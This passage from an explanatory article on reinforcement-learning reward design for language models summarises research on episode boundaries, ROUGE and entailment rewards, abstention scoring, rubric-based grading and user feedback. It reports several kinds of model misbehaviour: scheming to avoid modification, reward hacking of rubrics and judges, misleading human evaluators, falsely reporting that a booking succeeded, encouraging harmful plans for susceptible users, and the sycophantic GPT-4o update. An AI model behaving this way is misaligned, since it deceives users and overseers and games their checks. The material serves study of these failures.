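If α is 2, the second attempt earns 1 + 2 = 3 for correcting a wrong answer and 0 for leaving it wrong. It earns 1 for keeping a right answer and −2 for replacing it with a wrong one. With the bonus, a correct second answer earns 3 points more than a wrong one in either case, compared with 1 point more under the plain reward.

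The bonus for correcting a wrong answer also creates a new risk. Two correct answers earn 2 points in total, but a wrong answer followed by a right one earns 3. If training credited the first attempt with the bonus, it would favour making a deliberate mistake and then fixing it. This doesn't appear to have happened. After training, the model solved 60.0 percent of problems on the first attempt and 64.4 percent on the second.

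The second attempt added 4.4 points, compared with 2.6 without the bonus and 2.2 without the initial stage. The test had 500 problems, so a difference of two points is ten problems, too few to settle how much the bonus and the initial stage each contributed. The overall change, from losing 11.2 points on the second attempt to gaining 4.4, is much too large to be chance.

### Does the boundary hold?

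In each of these experiments, a few lines of code determined which rewards counted towards which step. A model trained this way can still optimise for what happens outside the episode boundary, either because the training process rewards more than its designers realise or because the model learns something broader than what training rewards.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) demonstrated unintended rewards with a simple test in which a learner repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Defecting gives a higher immediate reward, but cooperating increases the reward at the next step. The learner has a discount factor of 0, so its designers intend it to ignore the next step and defect.

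Some learners cooperated anyway when trained with population-based training, which runs several learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst with copies of the best. Suppose defecting gives 1 point now and cooperating gives 3 points at the next step. A learner that always cooperates averages 3 points per step, and one that always defects averages 1. Each learner's updates depend only on the immediate reward, but selection between learners depends on results over many steps, so it favours cooperation.

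Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action, also sometimes failed the test, even without selection between learners. This could happen with the same point values. A learner that repeats its actions in long streaks usually cooperates just after cooperating, and receives 3 points. It usually defects just after defecting, and receives 1. If it can't observe its previous action, it attributes that action's effect on the reward to its current action, so cooperating appears to give a higher immediate reward, although defecting always adds a point.

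Krueger and colleagues fixed both problems by moving learners between copies of the environment, so that each learner's choices affected another learner's rewards. They also simulated a recommendation system, in which population-based training produced learners that performed better by changing their users. These were toy environments, but chatbot developers select in a similar way if they train on single replies and then keep the version that users return to most often. They could end up keeping a version that makes users dependent on it, even though training never rewarded a reply for bringing the user back.

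Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs* distinguishes the "intuitive episode" from the "incentivized episode". The intuitive episode is the unit a designer would naturally name, such as a game, a conversation or a single reply. The incentivized episode is the period over which training pressures the model to produce good results. In the cooperation test, the intuitive episode was one step, but selection extended the incentivized episode over many. The incentivized episode can also be shorter than the intuitive one, as when a developer thinks of a chatbot as having conversations but rewards each reply separately. Carlsmith recommends checking which period a training process rewards, because it may differ from what the code calls an episode.

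Even an accurate boundary limits only what training rewards. Carlsmith allows that a model might develop goals about what happens after the incentivized episode. Such a model could seek high scores during training to avoid being changed, so its scores would not reveal its longer-term goals. He put the probability of this kind of scheming at about 25 percent, assuming that developers use ordinary methods to train goal-directed models capable of it. He based this estimate on arguments rather than experiments.

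Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge a similar objection to MONA, which they credit to Richard Ngo. Developers may give a model a persistent character, and that character could lead it to cheat over several steps even if reinforcement learning never encouraged such cheating. They also give a small example in which a policy that looks two steps ahead earns less over the full episode than one that looks only one step ahead, so shortening the horizon doesn't reliably limit what a policy achieves.

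The MONA paper answers that stumbling on a harmful strategy is much less dangerous than having training search for one. This is convincing for harmful strategies that are rare and complicated, but less so for a model that can already plan when training begins, because it wouldn't need to find the strategy by accident. In that case, MONA removes one reason to cheat and leaves the model's other reasons in place.

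CollabLLM shows a milder gap between what training rewarded and what the model learned. Training rewarded questions that improved the later conversation, but the model learned to ask more questions in general, even when a request was clear. This looks more like a broad habit of asking than an ability to judge accurately when asking will help. The grid-world agents similarly kept collecting shields after all the monsters were gone, a habit that had suited their training episodes.

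A developer could test the episode boundary in a language model by adapting Krueger and colleagues' experiment. Training would reward each reply separately, but some replies would earn slightly less reward and make the user's next request easier to answer well. If the model came to prefer those replies, the developer could give the next request to a different model and see whether the preference disappeared. If it disappeared, the first model was probably being rewarded across the episode boundary. If it remained, it more likely came from a habit that the model had before training or had generalised from something else.

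## Experiments on what the score measures

Changing the scoring rule can produce a different model even when the task and the episode stay the same. No rule measures everything that people want from an output, and a policy optimized hard enough against a rule tends to lose whatever the rule leaves out. Researchers have long run experiments that vary the scoring rule in summarization, because they were already training summarizers against automatic scores when OpenAI began using human choices.

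### Counting shared words

ROUGE, the usual automatic score for summaries, comes in several versions. ROUGE-1 counts the words that a summary shares with a human-written one, and ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If the human summary is "the dog bit the man", then "the man bit the dog" scores a perfect 1 on ROUGE-1, 0.75 on ROUGE-2 and 0.6 on ROUGE-L.

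Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, used ROUGE-L as the reward for a news summarizer, a type of recurrent neural network that predates today's language models. They first trained it to imitate human summaries, then continued training with either the ROUGE reward alone or a mixture of the reward and imitation. People then gave the summaries of 100 articles marks out of 10.

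| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 38.3 | 35.5 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE reward only | 41.2 | 39.1 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| ROUGE reward and imitation | 39.9 | 36.9 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

One of the articles is about the racing driver Jenson Button, whose car failed before the start of the Bahrain Grand Prix. The summary from the model trained on ROUGE alone opens with two sentences taken almost word for word from the article. It later reads "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race. To lead 2,000 laps." Its ROUGE-1 score was 50.0, compared with 41.6 for the imitation model's summary. Matching words count towards the overlap even outside a complete sentence, so fragments can raise the score. When Paulus and colleagues tried ROUGE-2 as the reward, the summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often broke off abruptly.

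The reward-only run also had nothing to keep the policy close to ordinary language, so ROUGE was not the only cause. In the mixed run, imitation kept the policy close, much as the KL penalty does in RLHF. But ROUGE is a weak guide even when it is optimised less strongly, as OpenAI found in 2020 when it used ROUGE scores only to select summaries.

### Rewarding what the source supports

A summary can share many words with a reference summary and still be false. Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, therefore rewarded summaries for following from the article. They used an entailment classifier, a model trained to judge whether one text follows from another. The reward, given at the end-of-sequence token, was the logarithm of the classifier's probability of "yes", and training also included a KL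 penalty. Before the penalty, a probability of 90 percent gives a reward of −0.11, and a probability of 1 percent gives −4.6.

The highest possible reward is 0, and a summary can approach it by claiming very little. For example, "Something happened" follows from every news article. An extra detail can lower the reward but doesn't raise it, so only the KL penalty pushes the policy to include it.

The training articles came from the BBC, and each article's opening sentence served as its summary. These sentences often contain facts that the rest of the article doesn't repeat, so a model that imitates them learns to add unsupported details. Human evaluators found that the remaining text fully supported only 24 percent of the opening sentences. The table compares three versions of an 11-billion-parameter model.

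| | Imitation only | Entailment reward, stronger KL penalty | Entailment reward, weaker KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported, according to the classifier | 64% | 83% | 95% |
| Supported, according to people | 27% | 39% | 57% |
| Covers the important points, according to people | 62% | 71% | 78% |
| Concise, according to people | 35% | 45% | 61% |
| ROUGE-1 | 45.3 | 44.8 | 41.8 |
| Average length | 21.7 words | 20.1 words | 17.7 words |
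| Words that also appear in the article | 69% | 72% | 75% |

The version that people liked best had the lowest ROUGE score. It used more of the article's vocabulary, but its copied passages still averaged about one word, so it did not become a copier like OpenAI's 2019 model. Using the classifier as a reward also worked better than using it to clean the data. When Roit and colleagues removed unsupported summaries from the training set and trained by imitation, people found 31 percent of the results supported. (The two versions with the entailment reward also differed in how randomly they sampled words, so the KL penalty may not explain the whole difference between them.)

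The policy became more accurate partly by becoming vaguer. Roit and colleagues examined 60 summaries whose classifier verdict changed during training. In 27 of them the policy had dropped a detail, and in 13 it had replaced a specific phrase with a broader one, such as "landed in Florida" with "returned to Earth". A model with 220 million parameters went much further and wrote summaries half as long as the references.

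The gap between 95 percent and 57 percent shows how much the classifier missed. People rejected 39 of 100 summaries from the best model, and 28 of these contained a small addition, such as a name, a number or a job title. One summary called Kevin O'Malley the Irish ambassador, although the article never gave his position. The classifier had accepted most of these additions, perhaps because its training data contained the same facts, so optimising harder against it would not have removed them.

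On the Reddit posts, the entailment reward led to shorter summaries than OpenAI's reward from human choices. Roit and colleagues' summaries averaged 27 words, slightly fewer than their imitation model's, and the classifier accepted 99 percent of them. OpenAI's 2020 summaries averaged 37 words, and the classifier accepted 95 percent. The underlying models differ, so this is only a rough comparison of the two rewards.

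### Marks and choices

People can score an output by giving it a mark or by choosing between it and another output. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, trained reward models on both kinds of judgment. They converted marks from 1 to 7 into a number a between 0 and 1 and used the loss

(σ(r(x, y)) − a)²

For choices, they discarded ties and used the same logistic loss as OpenAI.

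When labelers give marks, the reward model learns an absolute scale, so its scores for answers to different prompts are comparable. This works only if labelers keep to one standard. A labeler who has read a hundred improved summaries may give a 5 to one that would have earned a 7 at the start, and the reward model would learn the shift as a difference in quality. Choosing the better of two summaries requires no fixed standard and can separate two that would both have received a 6, but it doesn't show how good either summary is in absolute terms.

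Bansal and colleagues collected ratings of individual responses from Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter assistant, and choices between pairs of the same responses. For 500 pairs judged by people, the ratings implied the same result as the direct choice only 41 percent of the time. Most mismatches were a tie under one method and a winner under the other, but in 14 percent of all pairs the two methods gave opposite winners.

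Ordinary disagreement between people could explain much of the inconsistency that Bansal and colleagues attribute to the form of the feedback. They measured how often people agreed with one another's choices, giving half credit when only one side called a tie, and found 63 percent agreement. With the same half credit, agreement between marks and choices is also 63 percent, up from 41 percent without it.

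Their reward models provide better evidence of a difference. Each one picked the best of 64 Alpaca responses, and people compared its picks with responses from an older OpenAI model. Alpaca won 33.9 percent of these comparisons without any selection, 39.2 percent with the reward model trained on marks, and 45.1 percent with the one trained on choices. When people gave marks instead, the advantage of choices disappeared: the reward model trained on marks improved on Alpaca by 5.0 points and the one trained on choices by 4.3. A model can therefore do better in an evaluation partly because the evaluation uses the same form of judgment as the training data. GPT-3.5 supplied the training judgments for both reward models. The experiment covered only selection, and reinforcement learning could give different results because it is also sensitive to the scale of the scores.

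### When a guess pays

A program that checks answers usually gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A model with a 10 percent chance of being right then averages 0.1 points by guessing and 0 by saying "I don't know". If a wrong answer scores −1 instead, the same guess averages 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, and guessing scores better than "I don't know" only when the chance of being right is above 50 percent.

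In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show that a wrong answer must lose t/(1 − t) points if guessing is to raise the expected score only when the model's confidence is above t. That penalty is 3 points for a threshold of 75 percent and 9 points for 90 percent. They also prove that "I don't know" is never the best response under right-or-wrong grading, whatever the model believes about the answer.

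They argue that this is one reason why models still state falsehoods confidently after training meant to prevent it, and that initial training on text is another. If a fifth of the birthdays in that text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". They recommend stating the penalty for a wrong answer in each question's instructions, so that one model can be cautious when the penalty is large and guess when there is none. The paper contains no training experiment, and its conclusion holds only if developers train or choose models for their benchmark scores.

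In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained the same models with GRPO under two scoring rules. Both gave 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, but "I don't know" earned −1 under the right-or-wrong rule and 0 under the three-way rule. The figures below are for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model given factual questions from the CRAG benchmark and retrieved documents.

| | Before training | Right-or-wrong rule | Three-way rule |
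|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 48.8% | 60.3% | 56.6% |
| Wrong | 43.5% | 39.5% | 19.4% |
| Declined to answer | 7.7% | 0.2% | 24.0% |

Compared with the right-or-wrong rule, the three-way rule removed more than five wrong answers for every correct answer it lost. The loss of correct answers was sometimes larger. Without retrieved documents, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 28.6 percent correct and 70.6 percent wrong across four benchmarks under the right-or-wrong rule, compared with 18.6 percent correct and 12.9 percent wrong under the three-way rule. Whether this makes a better assistant depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

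GRPO complicates the threshold calculation. Suppose that half of the answers in a group are wrong and the other half are "I don't know". Under the right-or-wrong rule, they all earn the same reward, so the group provides no training signal. Under a three-way rule, "I don't know" has an advantage of 1 and the wrong answers have an advantage of −1. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, these advantages are the same whether the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point or 9. The size of the penalty affects training only through groups that also contain a correct answer.

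*KARL* (2026) describes how this can go wrong. Early in training, many groups contain no correct answer, so the policy may learn to decline every question. All rewards are then equal and learning stops. *Abstention as an Action* (2026) offers a theory of this collapse and presents it as a caveat to Kalai and colleagues' proposal. Wei and colleagues' models did not collapse under the same rewards, so the outcome must depend on other training details. *TIAR* (2026) replaces the fixed reward for declining with one that varies by question. It is 1 if all the model's attempts fail, 0 if half succeed, and −1 if all succeed.

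Small changes in the reward can greatly change how often a model declines to answer. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), a 2-billion-parameter model answering multiple-choice medical questions never declined when the reward for "I don't know" was −0.5, and always declined when it was 0.3. With the 0.3 reward, a 4-billion-parameter model declined 41 percent of the questions, and its wrong answers fell from 32.5 to 10.3 percent. On open-ended questions, the reward did not reduce false answers because the models wrote "I don't know" too rarely for training to reinforce it.

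### Scoring stated confidence

Another option is to let the model answer every question and also score the confidence it states. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used the reward

c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. An answer given with 80 percent confidence earns 0.96 if it is right and −0.64 if it is wrong.

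If an answer has probability p of being correct, a model that reports p as its confidence scores p − p(1 − p) = p² on average, and any other stated confidence scores less. Since p² rises with p, the best policy is to give the answer most likely to be correct and report its true probability. With an answer that has a 10 percent chance of being correct, the model scores 0.01 on average if it reports 10 percent confidence and −0.63 if it reports 90 percent.

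The squared penalty matters because with another standard way to score forecasts, the logarithm of the probability assigned to what actually happened, a deliberately wrong answer could score higher than an honest one. An honest answer with a 50 percent chance of being right would average 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while an answer the model knew to be wrong, given with zero confidence, would earn 0.

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of the necessary paragraphs. They measured calibration error by grouping answers by stated confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy.

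| | Before training | Right-or-wrong reward | Confidence reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, HotpotQA | 39.7% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Calibration error, HotpotQA | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Accuracy, six other datasets | 53.3% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Calibration error, six other datasets | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |

A model that is right 63 percent of the time and always claims to be certain has a calibration error of 0.37. The confidence reward almost eliminated this error and lowered accuracy by about one point. In a second experiment, on mathematics, calibration error was 0.26 with the right-or-wrong reward and 0.10 with the confidence reward, and accuracy was nearly the same, at 72.9 and 72.7 percent respectively.

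The right-or-wrong model had never had to state its confidence during training, so lack of practice may account for part of the difference. Asking it to analyse its uncertainty first reduced its error on HotpotQA only to 0.34, compared with 0.09 for the confidence-trained model without that analysis. The confidence-trained model still had a large error of 0.21 on unfamiliar datasets, and it sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other.

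### Checklists graded by language models

Open-ended writing has no answer key, so developers often write a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for each prompt, and have a language model check which criteria an answer meets. The reward is the combined weight of the criteria met, divided by the total weight of all the criteria. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives a medical example, in which a criterion requires the answer to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy.

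Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions with either a weak or a strong grader. A panel of three stronger models then checked the graders' decisions. During training with the weak grader, the share of newly credited medical criteria that the whole panel rejected rose from 39 to 65 percent. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15 and 21 percent. Typical mistakes were giving credit when the answer met only half of a two-part requirement, only implied a claim, or was on roughly the right topic.

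The strong grader could not correct a flaw in the rubrics. The panel preferred the trained medical model to the original for 86 percent of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original for 78 percent when it judged overall quality without them. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

Mahmoud and colleagues found that 90 percent of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting. Less than 9 percent depended on an answer being correct or leaving something out. Listing what a good answer contains is much easier than listing all the ways it could be misleading. Over training, answers became longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. The rubrics' emphasis on presence would explain these changes well, but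 nobody trained a model on rebalanced rubrics to confirm it. A judge bias towards short answers is an unlikely alternative explanation, since language models more often favour long ones.

A score can discourage padding by also counting what doesn't belong. In *Robust Summarization of Doctor-Patient Conversations* (2026), the reward for a medical note combines recall, the share of the reference note's concepts that it includes, with precision, the share of its own concepts that appear in the reference. The combination is the F1 score:

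2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the reference has ten concepts, a note that lists all ten and thirty others scores 0.4, while a note with eight correct concepts and two others scores 0.8. The larger of the two systems had the lowest rate of invented claims in a competition, 0.08 percent, and showed no sign of padding its notes with extra concepts. The paper attributes this to precision but reports no run without it.

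Measuring precision helps only if it is measured on the summary itself. In *SUMONE*, the judge measures it on a history reconstructed from the summary, so without the length penalty, a summary that kept most of the history could score well. In *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model wrote short user profiles from several sources. A reward based on log probabilities produced profiles that were less accurate and less concise than those from the alternatives.

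### Planting a preference in the judge

It is usually hard to tell which of a judge's preferences a policy has exploited. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by adding a known preference to an otherwise unchanged score. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on instruction-following tasks or health questions. In some runs, an answer earned an extra 0.5 if a second judge found a particular feature in it: certain words, a phrase of blessing, praise for the answer itself, or a specific format.

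The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings, after 68 to 478 updates. It generally did so sooner when the feature was already more common in good answers than in bad ones, probably because training on good answers then reinforced the feature too. It did not learn to exploit the bonus for blessings in instruction-following tasks or for the special format in health answers, and may have produced these features too rarely to discover the bonus.

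On a health benchmark, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training with the ordinary score, and 36.1 after training with the bonus for self-praise. On an instruction-following benchmark, the corresponding scores were 31.7, 33.3 and 23.7. But a developer who relied on a language model to judge answers to general requests would have chosen the self-praising model trained on instructions, which scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for the one trained without a bonus. Wang and colleagues suspect that this judge shared some of the planted preferences.

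Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tried to make rubrics harder to exploit by ignoring a random selection of the criteria at each update. They scored all answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so the scores stayed comparable. The method targets habits that satisfy a general criterion on any prompt, such as opening every answer with a neat bulleted list to look well organised.

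When an 8-billion-parameter model was trained with the full rubrics, its score on science questions from a stronger judge fell 21.5 points from its peak by the 600th update. When about half of the criteria were left out each time, the score fell 16.4 points. The peaks were 67.5 and 69.8 percent respectively, so stopping the full-rubric run at its peak would have achieved most of the benefit of leaving criteria out. But the training judge's score did not show when that peak occurred, and the stronger judge cost about 20 times as much to run.

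## Feedback from people who cannot see the full result

A grader with sound criteria may still give a misleading score because they can't see all the facts. People who judge answers under time pressure can't check everything, and chatbot users usually rate advice before they have acted on it. Training then rewards answers that looked good when they were rated. This may be one reason OpenAI's labelers in 2019 favoured copied sentences, which they could verify quickly.

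### Three minutes to check an answer

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training makes wrong answers harder to catch. In one task, a 7-billion-parameter model answered questions about passages averaging 5,000 tokens by choosing one of two options and arguing for it. In the other, a model of similar size wrote programs to solve algorithmic problems. The 35 people hired to judge the answers could read the passage and had three minutes for each answer. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. Judges earned more money for correct judgments.

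The training reward came from reward models and tests, not from these evaluators. For the questions, the team used PPO with one of two reward models. One was trained on people's judgments of similar answers and arguments, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' replies to prompts they wrote themselves. For the programs, the reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise, because a pilot study had found that evaluators relied on two or three simple tests.

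| | Questions, task-specific reward model | Questions, general reward model | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in evaluators' approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' true correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The last row covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so its before and after figures are comparable. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators did worse than chance. They had not become careless, since they used the full three minutes on the questions both times and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's.

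Evaluators found the trained model's invented evidence more convincing, and its arguments contradicted themselves less often. The incorrect programs it wrote were harder to read, so evaluators had to rely more on tests. One such program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8 percent of the benchmark's tests. The original model's attempt at the same problem passed 58.3 percent of the benchmark's tests but failed the evaluator's first test.

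Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on true correctness. Correctness rose, and evaluators' acceptance of wrong outputs increased much less than with the imperfect rewards. Only the reward differed, so within this set-up the comparison is good evidence that the imperfect rewards made the models more misleading.

### A reward model without the passage

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the original experiment's code and found that the training software had cut the passages to 482 tokens. According to GPT-4o, 86 to 88 percent of the shortened passages did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models received no passage at all. A policy trained this way often can't find the answer, and the reward model can't check it, so the policy has little to gain except by sounding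 right. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the model chose the same answer letter about 98 percent of the time.

They then gave the full passage to both the policy and the general reward model, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, whereas it had fallen from about 52 to 50 in the original experiment. In another run, they kept the newer model and the reasoning step but cut the policy's passages short and withheld them from the reward model, as in the original experiment. Accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. Access to the passage therefore explains most of the gain in accuracy, while the original decline also depended on something else they had changed.

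A second version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, includes a reply from the original team. They point out that popular training software often truncates long inputs, and explain that they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long article. The second point is only partly convincing. Their own evaluators had the passage and three minutes to search it, so a reward model without it is a worse judge than the people it stands in for.

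The experiment still shows that a model trained on scores from an uninformed grader can produce arguments that fool people who have more information than the grader had. It is weak evidence that ordinary RLHF does this, since a developer would normally give the policy and the reward model the text they need. The programming result has held up somewhat better. Chandna and colleagues found that the software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, and they suspect that a tight limit on output length encouraged dense code, but they did not retrain the programming model or repeat any of the human evaluations.

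### Rating advice before and after the outcome

A judge can also lack information because the relevant events haven't happened yet. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, built an online shop to study this. A chatbot could see the price and eight features of each of three products. Another language model, Llama 3.1 70B, played a customer with one requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, who had to ask the chatbot about the products and then bought one or left. Llama also compared pairs of conversations to provide the training feedback.

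In one version, the simulated customer gave feedback straight after deciding. In the other, which Liang and colleagues call hindsight simulation, the customer first learned whether the purchase met the requirement. The chatbot's task was the same in both versions, which differed only in what the customer knew when giving feedback.

They measured the true usefulness of the advice as follows:

- **No purchase:** 0.
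- **A product that fails the requirement:** −1.
- **A suitable product:** the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

If the cheapest 8K television costs $1,500 and the customer pays $1,800 for another one, the advice scores 0.83.

With PPO and immediate feedback, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model reached an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but an average usefulness of −0.71. Since no purchase can score below −1, at least 71 percent of the simulated customers must have bought something unsuitable. With hindsight feedback, satisfaction was 0.41 and usefulness was 0.18. DPO gave a similar pattern. In one example, the model trained on immediate feedback claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution, while the model trained on hindsight feedback correctly told the customer that none did.

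Liang and colleagues then asked 200 people to shop with one of two chatbots, both based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained with DPO. Participants rated the service after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers had learned whether the product was suitable.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
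| Satisfaction after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True usefulness | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

A developer who collected only the first rating would have seen no real difference between the chatbots.

Hindsight works here because the chatbot's words can influence what the customer buys but not which features the product has. A false claim may win a sale, but the customer then finds out it was false and rates the conversation lower. In the loan experiment with MONA, by contrast, the later result depended on how another model responded to the summary's tone, so using that result as a score brought the cheating back.

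The benefit also depends on how much of the future the judge sees. Suppose that each step after the conversation brings a reward between 0 and 1, and that the discount factor γ is 0.9. If the judge sees N steps ahead, Liang and colleagues' bound on how much the unseen steps can change a comparison is

γ^(N+1) / (1 − γ)

The bound shrinks quickly, from 9 points when N is 0 to about 1.1 points when N is 20, but harm that appears only after the last visible step can still go unscored.

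The shop is a favourable case because one fact determines whether the purchase was good, and hindsight reveals that fact. Even simulation by the small chatbot's own model raised usefulness to 0.12. Predicting what follows from advice to leave a job or a partner is much harder, and a simulator that is wrong in a consistent direction would train the chatbot towards the simulator's mistakes.

### When a few users reward harmful replies

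Paid labelers usually judge conversations between a model and someone else, but when users give the feedback, the conversation can contain a good deal of information about the person who will judge the model's next reply. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied how training affects a model's use of that information. They started with a safety-trained, 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and used language models to simulate users, whose reactions worked like a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

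In one scenario, the chatbot tried to make a booking, and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about errors, and after training the chatbot often falsely reported success. In another, users discussed personal problems. Some approved when the chatbot encouraged plans that would harm them, and it learned to do so. Even when only 2 percent of users were like this, it learned to encourage such plans from those users while giving the rest appropriate advice.

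Even so small a group can affect what the model learns. Suppose a candid reply scores 1 point with ordinary users and 0 with susceptible ones, and a harmful reply scores the reverse. If 2 percent of users are susceptible, a model that is candid with everyone averages 0.98 points, while one that gives only susceptible users the harmful reply averages 1. The overall gain is tiny, but in a conversation with a susceptible user the harmful reply scores a full point more. In standard RLHF, the formula for the optimal policy applies to each prompt separately, so the rarity of such users doesn't change the result. It only means that training has fewer examples to learn from.

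Scores on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity often barely changed, so they revealed little of the harmful behaviour. When only 2 percent of users were susceptible, the scores matched the original model's. Adding safety data to the training improved the scores but removed little of the harmful behaviour. Williams and colleagues also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking scenario the chatbot stopped lying about the error and began talking users out of booking.

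The users in this experiment were simulated, and the researchers deliberately made some of them reward bad replies. The background given to the chatbot usually hinted that these users were gullible or dependent, although the result held without such hints. The experiment is therefore good evidence of what training can do with this kind of feedback, but it doesn't show how many real users give it.

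### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI published two accounts of the sycophantic GPT-4o update that it released and withdrew in April 2025. In the first, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In the second, from 2 May, it said the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also changed the use of memory and included fresher data, among other changes. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check".

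This doesn't identify a single cause, and there may not have been one. Suppose the main reward scores a candid reply 1 point higher than a flattering one. The thumbs ratings favour the flattering reply by 0.6, and some other change adds another 0.6 in the same direction. Neither alone reverses the order, but together they put the flattering reply ahead by 0.2. Removing either would prevent the problem, so neither can be singled out as the cause. Separating the contributions would require training versions with different combinations of changes, and even three changes make eight combinations. OpenAI has not published such a comparison. It saw some cases in which memory made sycophancy worse, but no evidence of a broad effect.

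The tests before release had a related weakness. OpenAI's offline evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. But such trials are judged partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update had also been trained on. A model that has learned to please users in the moment should do well on that measure whether or not its advice is good. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI decided to trust the users' reactions. Nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy, and the release process had no test for it.

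The rollout finished on a Friday. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions as a stopgap before restoring the earlier version. Afterwards it promised to add sycophancy tests, let behaviour problems block a release even when the metrics look good, and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned an optional trial phase for users who want to give direct feedback. In its first account, OpenAI said it was also revising its use of feedback "to heavily weight long-term user satisfaction", which would change when users' judgments are made as well as how much they count. Neither account describes how OpenAI would measure that satisfaction.

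### Sycophancy before human feedback

Researchers disagree about how much sycophancy comes from preference training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) follows fully open models through every saved stage of training and finds that sycophancy arises mainly in the initial training on text and in supervised fine-tuning. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes earlier results that conflict. One study found sycophancy in models with only initial training, a later check on OpenAI's models did not reproduce this, and a comparison of 17 models found that alignment training amplifies sycophancy.

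*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) offers a condition that could reconcile some of these findings. Preference training increases sycophancy when sycophantic replies are overrepresented among the starting model's highest-scoring replies. The formula for the optimal policy shows why the highest scores matter more than the average. Suppose 20 percent of a model's replies are sycophantic, and people love half of these (a score of 2) and hate the other half (−2). Every other reply scores 0.5. With β at 1, the total weight of the sycophantic replies is

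0.2 × (e² + e⁻²)/2 = 0.75

and that of the others is 0.8 × e^0.5 = 1.32. The share of sycophantic replies therefore rises from 20 to 36 percent, although their average score is lower. With different scores the share would fall, so preference training can amplify sycophancy in one model and reduce it in another. Either way, training works on a tendency that was already there.

The earlier version of GPT-4o is a useful baseline for judging the update. Some of the sycophancy in both versions may have come from their initial training, but something in the update made it noticeably worse.

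### Training on real reactions

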